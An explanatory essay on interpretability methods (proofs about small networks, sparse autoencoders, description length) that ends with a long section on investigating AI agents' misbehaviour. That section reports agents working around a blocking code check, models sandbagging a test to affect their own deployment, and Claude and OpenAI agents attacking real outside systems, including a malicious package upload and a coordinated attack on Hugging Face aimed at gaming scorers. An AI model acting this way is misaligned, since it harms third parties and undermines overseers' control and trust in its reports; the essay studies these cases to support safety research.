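Understanding how the parts combine makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowers the guarantee much more. The last two rows differ because assuming the worst about each part separately allows for combinations that never occur, which is also why the second stall's proof failed. Gross and colleagues also found that, among certain proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely. So the length of a proof is informative only together with the guarantee it provides.

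### What the proofs showed about the group networks

Wu and colleagues found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. The matrices that the networks learn move a small set of points onto one another, much as turning a tetrahedron moves each corner to where another corner was. Each neuron's weights depend on the positions of these points, so researchers can interpret the same neuron as part of a matrix or as a test for cosets, depending on which they are looking for.

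They trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five things and tried to prove that each was accurate. Running a network on every pair of rearrangements took 2.20 seconds on average and guaranteed 100% accuracy. Proofs based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. Proofs based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network.

The average of 50.4% is misleading because the guarantee was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. On inspection, the researchers found that 45 of the networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. The failed proofs had therefore helped the researchers find networks they did not yet understand.

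The coset explanation's score of 0% does not show that it is false. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof, as with the second fruit stall. They did not score the matrix explanation in this comparison because it leaves the multiplication step as a black box. The proofs strongly support the new explanation for about half the networks, but they do not rank the two older ones.

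Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results were in the same direction as before. An intervention supports an explanation only if rival explanations predict a different result, and these interventions did not distinguish the coset explanation from every rival.

The best explanation in this case was the longest of the three to state, because it also describes how the neurons fit together. This detail makes the short proof possible. Someone who preferred the shortest explanation would have chosen one that left out how the network gets its answer.

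So far the method works only for small networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how researchers could, in principle, produce such proofs automatically using a crosscoder, a tool that looks for features across several layers of a network at once. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the resulting bounds were informative within some individual layers but useless for the whole model, because the possible errors were too large.

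### Which features count as real

Researchers usually start explaining a larger network by looking for the features it represents. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct the activity of one layer from a long list of features. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder adds up a fixed pattern of activity for each one. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers use this penalty because they expect a few active features to be easier for people to understand than many.

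But one can always reduce the number of active features by making the list of features longer. In the extreme case, the list has a separate feature for every possible text, so exactly one is active at a time, which is as sparse as possible but explains nothing.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimising description length instead. If *L₀* features are active out of a list of *D*, and it takes *B* bits to state the strength of each, then describing the activity takes roughly

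*L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits*

They apply this to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with *B* = 7:

| Description of one layer's activity | Numbers to state | Length of list | Bits per word or word piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw activity | 768 | No list needed | 5,376 |
| A typical sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

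The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because it multiplied *B* by log₂ *D* instead of adding them. With the corrected figure, this description is shorter than the raw activity but still longer than the typical autoencoder's. Choosing by description length rather than sparsity therefore means preferring the typical autoencoder to one feature for every text. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the autoencoder, because its reconstruction loses 7% of the variation in the activity. But the formula also leaves out the bits needed to state the list of features itself, and a list with one feature for every text would need an enormous number of them.

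Description length can also determine whether a combination deserves a feature of its own. Suppose that 10% of words come from French texts and 10% from texts about cooking. An autoencoder could have two features, "French" and "cooking", which are both active for a French recipe. Or it could have three, "French but not cooking", "cooking but not French" and "French cooking", of which at most one is active. Stating whether a feature with probability *p* is active takes, on average,

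*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits*

Adding this up for each feature gives the following results:

| Words that are from French texts about cooking | Average active, two features | Average active, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Sparsity favours three features in both rows, but description length favours a separate feature for French cooking only in the second row, where the two topics usually occur together. The difference matters because large sparse autoencoders tend to split features needlessly, for example by learning dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

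Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared ones that were equally accurate. The sparsest autoencoder's features looked like whole digits from the data, and the least sparse one's looked like small fragments. The features of the autoencoder with the shortest description looked like pen strokes, which can be combined to form many digits.

It makes sense to describe digits in terms of strokes, but a short description can still include information that the network never uses. Researchers therefore have to test features by intervention, whichever measure of simplicity they used to select them.

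Features can also be unstable. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compared the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, the average overlap was at most 0.37 after one word was replaced with a synonym, and 0.13 after the sentence was rephrased. In one example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture.

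Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-word changes, but the autoencoder also adds errors. When Ladner and Althoff retrained an autoencoder to stay accurate under changes of wording, the largest error they could not rule out fell by about 90%, and the number of active features fell by 81%, to about 14. An explanation can therefore become both simpler and more faithful, though in this case only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a change of wording.

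### Dividing up the weights

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activity but not the weights that produce it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies description length to the weights. Its method splits them into components that add up to approximately the original network, and tries to minimise the total complexity, in bits, of the components used on any one input.

Researchers have to choose a setting, α, that controls how finely they split the network. If α is 0, all the components merge into one, and the whole network becomes the explanation of everything it does. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which divides up the weights of a language model, also groups small pieces into components by description length. Its version of α controls how strongly the measure favours reducing the amount someone has to read to understand a single output. The other part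 of the measure favours reusing the same sets of components for many outputs, on the assumption that this makes separate explanations easier to combine.

Description length can therefore rank the possible splits only after someone chooses the setting, and a good choice depends on the question. A developer who wants to know why the model cut one line from one letter has reason to keep the explanation of that output short. If she wants to know how the model edits letters in general, she should care more about components that recur.

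### Several explanations that fit equally well

Sometimes there may be no single best explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical tasks such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, and not both". Another is "A but not B, or B but not A". Each uses three logical operations if "but not" counts as one, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

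Their XOR network had only six hidden neurons, few enough to check every candidate explanation. They found four kinds of ambiguity:

- Several different circuits within the network could each compute XOR perfectly without the rest.
- A single circuit could have several valid interpretations of what its neurons compute.
- Two different algorithms both matched the network perfectly, even when the researchers intervened on its internal states.
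- The same algorithm matched in several different places.

Some of these findings need not conflict. A network can compute the same thing twice, as the fruit stall's network did when *h₁* and *h₃* both added up the fruit, and then the computation does happen in both places. But this duplication does not explain how one circuit can have several interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could settle for explanations that let them predict and control a network, without requiring a unique one. This is reasonable for a network that computes XOR, which has only four possible inputs, because researchers can test an explanation on all of them. They can't do this for a large network, which will receive inputs they haven't tested. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that two networks with equally low training error can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on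 which algorithm each has learned. So even if the predictions from two explanations of a language model match on every test so far, a developer has a practical reason to find out where they would differ.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's behaviour on a given range of inputs has a unique ideal explanation, which real explanations approach to varying degrees. The XOR results show that perfect scores on existing tests are not enough to identify this ideal explanation. They do not refute the claim that there is exactly one, because a stricter standard might rule out all but one of the candidates.

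### Whether trained networks are simple

Parsimony would be a better guide if training tended to produce simple mechanisms. *Goal-directedness: exploring explanations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that the simplest way to predict a system need not match how the system works. For example, the simplest way to predict Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to easy sums is to add the numbers, but the model combines a rough estimate with a separately calculated last digit.

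There is evidence that training favours simple functions, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* argues that this bias is strong and helps to explain why networks do well on new data. But a network can use a fairly complicated method to compute a simple function, as Haiku does for addition.

The group networks provide more direct evidence about mechanisms. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a neuron that starts with a random mixture of irreducible representations almost certainly ends training with just one. An irreducible representation is a set of matrices that can't be broken down into smaller ones. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs, trained on every pair of elements in the group.

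Wu and colleagues explained why networks learn some representations more often than others. Two of the representations for rearrangements of five things use four-by-four matrices, yet networks learn one much more often. That one needs a circuit of at least 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100. Across all the representations, the order of frequency matched the size of the smallest set of points each one needs, which determines the number of neurons, and not the size of the matrices. This suggests that researchers can make progress on the open question about simplicity by testing which measure best predicts what training produces, instead of choosing one because it seems natural.

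This bias does not determine what a given network learns. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with different random starting weights learned different combinations of representations, and *Math for AI safety* notes that researchers still discover which ones a network uses only after training it. He and colleagues proved that for groups in which the order of combining elements does not matter, such as adding hours on a clock, a neuron with suitably random starting weights is equally likely to end up with any nontrivial representation. In such cases, simplicity gives no reason to expect one of these representations over another.

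Trained networks may also contain parts with no simple description. Gross and colleagues could not explain some parts of their networks, so they treated those parts as noise. The noise was small in practice, but they did not know why, so they had to assume that it could build up from one part to the next. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why it does not build up.

### Neurons that may be easier to read

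Anthropic's researchers used a replacement model in the Dallas study because individual neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things. Findings from late 2026 have weakened that reason. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (October 2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons are understandable on their own. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

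If these findings hold for other models, neurons have an advantage over the features of a sparse autoencoder. They are already part of the network, so researchers do not have to train a second network to find them or worry about how well it imitates the first. Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas study with ordinary neurons, which supports the same conclusion. The findings would also mean that researchers underestimated how simple a description in terms of neurons could be, partly because they had not yet found the right way to describe what each neuron does.

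The findings don't rule out that a neuron with one main function also has minor ones, which could matter in the unusual situations that safety researchers worry about. A neuron that contributes only one concept at a time might still contribute different concepts in different texts.

Even readable neurons would not be enough to explain a network. In the networks that combined rearrangements, Stander and colleagues matched over 99% of the neurons to particular cosets. But researchers needed another study to work out how those neurons together produced the answer, and its explanation fitted only about half of the networks.

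## Finding out why AI agents misbehaved

An AI agent may take thousands of steps before it does something harmful, and nobody can yet explain such a run neuron by neuron. Investigators mostly rely on what the agent wrote and did, and on experiments in which they change its instructions or surroundings and run it again. *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out a method for this work, which a companion post calls model forensics.

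### One act, several motives

Suppose a company finds that its coding agent has deleted the code that monitors its actions. The companion post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, points out that the agent may only have been trying to make the software faster. If so, a simple filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should be enough. But if the agent was trying to escape oversight, it would look for a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

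The post calls a harmful act misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. The distinction depends on what the system knew, which can't be determined from the act alone. In one of the post's examples, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after researchers had planted false and defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like deception, but closer inspection showed that the model had taken the planted text for an attempt to hijack it, and it had been trained to ignore such attempts.

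The post defines a motivation as a simple, easily described factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. This is a version of the intentional stance, and it lets investigators call a model lazy without deciding whether it feels reluctant to work. They want to avoid that question because one part of a network might drive an act while another part represents disapproval of it. However, a factor can explain what a model does in many contexts without showing what the model knew, so finding a motivation is not enough to tell misalignment from a mistake.

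*Model Incrimination* recommends that investigators first read the agent's chain of thought for hypotheses, then test each one by changing the agent's instructions or surroundings. Since nobody can look up the true motive, the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

Reading a model's stated reasons is not enough to find out how much each one mattered. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. A file that came with the task revealed that the company's main client used its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model raised the problem in the email in 65% of runs, giving many reasons, including ethics, the law and the investors' interests. Ethics was not the reason it cited most often, but removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%, a drop about three times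 as large as any other single change produced. The recipient also affected the rate, which was 88% when the email went to the company's board, 23% when it went to a regulator and 11% when it went to landlords.

### Why Kimi K2 Thinking avoided the type errors

A related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had to set up a software library to check automatically for type errors, such as text where the program needs a number, before anyone could save a change. It then had to save one small file, but the check blocked the file because the library already contained a great many type errors. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by working around the check. It worked around the check in 13% of runs.

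The agent sometimes remarked in its chain of thought that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, or that its own approach was better than the user's. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how the investigators tested three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model was avoiding work | With fewer errors to fix, it will use workarounds less often | The rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell |
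| It thought it was not supposed to fix the errors | Asked what someone else should do in this situation, it will sometimes advise against fixing them | It never did |
| It knew that the developer would disapprove | Allowed to choose how much of its work a reviewer will see, it will choose a narrow review more often after a workaround | It never did |

The investigators concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. The first result supports laziness in their sense of the word, because the model used fewer workarounds when there was less work. It is weaker evidence about the model's reason for using them. A model that treated hundreds of repairs as beyond the scope of a simple request would also use fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors. The second result counts against this explanation, though a model might advise someone else differently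 from how it acts when it has to do the work itself.

The third result is the hardest to interpret. People who knowingly cut a corner don't always hide it, so a model could know that the developer would disapprove and still choose the wide review. The investigators add that the model may have suspected it was being tested, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover anything up, and they accept that they could easily be wrong. They have a good causal answer to why the model used a workaround rather than fixing the errors, but they don't know whether it thought it was doing wrong.

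### Whether o3 was confused

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In one arithmetic test, the model can read a document stating that if it scores above 50%, the developers will not deploy it and will train it to forget arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 both sandbagged in some runs. They may have wanted to affect their own deployment or been confused about what the user wanted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that R1 often read the document as an instruction to score low.

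The investigators then tried two changes on o3:

- They removed a sentence from the prompt about seeing whether the model could be deployed, made the document longer, and marked the passage about consequences as being for developers only.
- They moved that passage into a record of changes to the document. A note explained that the developers had taken it out because a model should not see it during testing, although the policy still applied.

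The sandbagging stopped both times. The investigators first wrote that confusion fully explained both models' behaviour. They later withdrew this wording for o3, whose full chain of thought they could not read.

They did so after a researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, raised an objection. The researcher argued that if o3 had simply misread the document as an instruction, it should also have scored low when a high score led to a loss of points, a spreadsheet update or a change in EU regulation, but it did not. The investigators replied that the prompt had mentioned deployment, so only a threat to deployment would have given o3 conflicting signals about what the user wanted. The researcher then produced results from prompts that did not mention deployment. With a minimal prompt, the original consequences still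 lowered o3's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, while the unrelated ones had no significant effect. The investigators agreed that this answered their point.

The two sides still disagree about what an intervention can show. The researcher thinks some change of wording will make almost any misbehaviour disappear, even in a model trained to sandbag, so its disappearance is not evidence that the model was confused. Models can also reason their way into believing that the user wants what they are about to do. The investigators answer that they did not keep trying changes until one worked. They designed each of their two changes to remove only the confusion, developed them on R1, and applied them to o3 without further adjustment.

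That is a fair defence against the charge of searching for a result, but the experiments still don't rule out a mixture of motives. Suppose o3 had a weak preference for being deployed and acted on it only when it could assume the user didn't mind. Then either making the user's wishes clear or removing the threat to deployment would stop the sandbagging. The same results would fit a model that guessed the user would prefer to keep it in service and scored low for the user's sake. The experiments show several things that o3's low scores depended on, but not o3's reason for scoring low. The researcher claims only that a wish to affect deployment explains part of the behaviour. The investigators find this plausible but think the evidence for it is weak.

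### Anthropic's two explanations

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during three tests of their hacking ability. It later found a fourth case. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of data on a target machine. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

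In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The models had often written this in their chains of thought. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the attacks to motivated reasoning and recklessness, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the targets were real. It added that the tests had contributed to the behaviour, because a model that has just been told it has no internet access has some reason to doubt that it is seeing the internet.

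In September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

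Its researchers used four kinds of evidence:

- They read the models' chains of thought.
- They stopped the recorded runs at various points and asked the model questions.
- They went back to a chosen point, edited what the model had seen or written, and let it continue many times, which they call resampling.
- They examined activations, mainly with natural language autoencoders, the tools that turn a model's internal activity into short descriptions.

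Anthropic trusts the first two most because researchers have the most experience with them. This is a little surprising, since the July explanation came from accepting the chain of thought as true. Resampling does not depend on a model's honesty, and it was the most useful method for distinguishing between the explanations.

### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the most worrying. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model described 72% of the outputs it received as part of a simulation and 1% as signs of the real internet. But when the researchers showed the same outputs to other copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the rest of the run, the copies judged 79% of them to be from real systems.

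Part of this difference is reasonable, because the copies had not read that there was no internet access. Suppose each output is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one output, someone with no prior opinion should think the internet is 80% likely to be real, while someone who was 95% sure it was simulated should think this is only 17% likely. But if the outputs are independent, the second person's estimate should rise to 77% after three of them and to more than 99.9% after ten. So the prompt could justify discounting one output, but not continuing to discount them throughout a long run.

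As evidence grew that the model was affecting real systems, its answers acknowledged this possibility less often. Shortly after settling on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that it might be affecting real systems, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. It was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read (27% against 13%). When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

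Resampling tested the July explanation. The researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, after making the target system look more clearly real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns both with and without this change. If it had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it act less often.

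A blunter message did work. When one line stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. So the upload did depend on what the model believed, but any room to doubt that the system was live was enough for it to continue. This fits recklessness better than an honest belief that nothing was real.

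The model's recent activity mattered too. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the misbehavior in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's turns came in between. This is useful to developers because it suggests that a single instruction at the start of a long task may not be enough.

The activations add little, and Anthropic regards them as inconclusive on their own. The model's reasoning referred to a simulation at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of those the autoencoder's description indicated that the system was real. Some descriptions of the model's answers to questions mentioned "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic notes that this might simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

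The investigation therefore explains fairly well why Mythos 5 continued rather than stopping. It does not establish whether the model continued because it thought it was in a simulation or used the simulation as an excuse for something it would have done anyway. It is also hard to say whether this was misalignment or a mistake. A driver who avoids looking at her speedometer may not know that she is speeding, but she has not made an innocent mistake. Likewise, a model's biased treatment of the evidence may keep it from realising that it is causing harm.

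Anthropic also rebuilt parts of the incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and in all of those runs it reasoned that the systems, or the people it dealt with, were fake. This time they were fake, so the experiment cannot show what the model would have done if it had been sure they were real.

### The model that tested whether the internet was real

The second model was an unreleased research model of roughly the same ability. Its target machine shut down partway through the task, and the model reached the real internet while looking for it. It tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then attacked machines that it took for other competitors' targets, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

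A perfect replica of the internet would produce the same outputs as the internet, so no test result could count against the replica hypothesis. The hypothesis is weak because hardly anyone would build such a replica for a hacking exercise. The model also read the evidence selectively. It counted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy of the model counted 66%. When the researchers asked whether its reasoning had been biased, the model at least partly agreed every time, while Mythos 5 was much less willing to agree.

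The model may have stopped because it cared about real victims, but when the researchers reran it from the point where it had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. Recognising a real company therefore made a difference, but the model usually failed to conclude on its own that the company was real.

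In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a way to end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. In every rerun, the model then gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. This suggests a simple remedy and identifies a cause that nobody would find by asking what the model believed. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

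The activations again provided only weak evidence. In 225 of 300 answers, the research model said it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of these it continued with its task. The autoencoder showed stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable signs in answers where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. The experiments show what would have made this model stop, but leave open whether it knew that it was rationalising.

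### The model that knew its target was real

The July explanation never fitted Claude Opus 4.7. The model could not find the data on its assigned target, searched more widely, and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In its reasoning, it described the company's website and users as real. When the researchers questioned it, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. When they asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

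The researchers then changed what the model saw just before the attack. The table shows how often the model afterwards interacted with the real system in any way, even just to read pages.

| Change | Reruns in which it acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
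| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence about permission made a large difference. So "it thought the target was part of the exercise" is a much better explanation than "it thought the target was simulated". The better explanation also fits the version of Opus 4.6, which never described its surroundings as simulated but treated its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning.

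For Opus 4.7, this comes close to answering the question about its reason. The model took the shared name and its ability to reach the system to mean that the company was included, and its behaviour changed when that assumption became hard to maintain. Anthropic has not explained why the model almost never questioned the assumption. In reruns of the key moments, the model raised ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

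### Looking for the cause in training

To explain how the models came to reason in these ways, Anthropic looked for a structuring cause in their training, but did not find a single root cause. The share of Mythos 5's training episodes that contained mild biased reasoning fell from about 3.4% early in one stage of training to 2.0% late in it, so the stage did not seem to be rewarding the habit. In a few flawed exercises, the model had excused reckless acts by reasoning, correctly, that the websites were simulated. Anthropic suggests that training in so many simulations may lead a model to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

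Anthropic had also left out some exercises designed to teach appropriate limits when training the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers continued training from the same midpoint with more of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the model at the midpoint. So the exercises reduce biased reasoning, but that does not show that a lack of them caused it.

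Biased reasoning also cannot fully explain why Mythos 5 behaved worse than other models. Opus 4.6 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the same scale, but took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs in the rebuilt incident, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two tests used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that recklessness, greater ability or something else also contributed.

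For the August account, Anthropic deliberately trained another model on 80 exercises where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model would attack outside systems to succeed at its task, and the same model without this training was less prone to do so. This is a how-possibly explanation of the real incidents because it shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour. Anthropic does not believe that cheating in training was the sole cause.

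Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, independently investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

METR had already investigated a larger incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability in which many tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not intended, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and chains of thought. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

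The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 attackers who had joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the program that would score their work, or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
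| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of their task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents wanted information about the scoring program because they hoped to trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. But the table lists an average of almost four reasons per agent, and an agent may mention a reason that didn't influence what it did. The AI classifiers also tried to identify each agent's main reason. They chose information about the scoring program for about 60% of agents, and task solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR warns that these two categories were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined in hoping to find something useful.

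The evidence about what the agents knew is stronger. METR found that the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and found none that thought it was an intended part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to take part because the activity was malicious, but ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

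In model forensics, an agent counts as misaligned if it recognises that it is violating the user's intent and continues, even if it only wants a passing score. An agent's written admission that its targets are out of bounds is also better evidence of what it believed than the excuse that they are simulated, because an agent that is rationalising has a motive to write the excuse but no obvious motive to write the admission.

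METR could not test any of these explanations by resampling because it could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, an internal research model that OpenAI had since withdrawn. METR knows what reasons the agents gave, but not whether the agents would have stayed out of the attack without those reasons. With access to the model, the investigators might have removed the mention of a scoring program, for example, or the messages showing that others had already joined, to see whether the agents still took part.

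The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, because the transcripts were too long for three people. They checked some of its work but had no time to inspect the classifications in the table carefully. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it read about, so its summaries may be too charitable. It was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it misled them.

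The scope that METR had agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why they treated one another's requests as instructions, but METR did not investigate that possibility.
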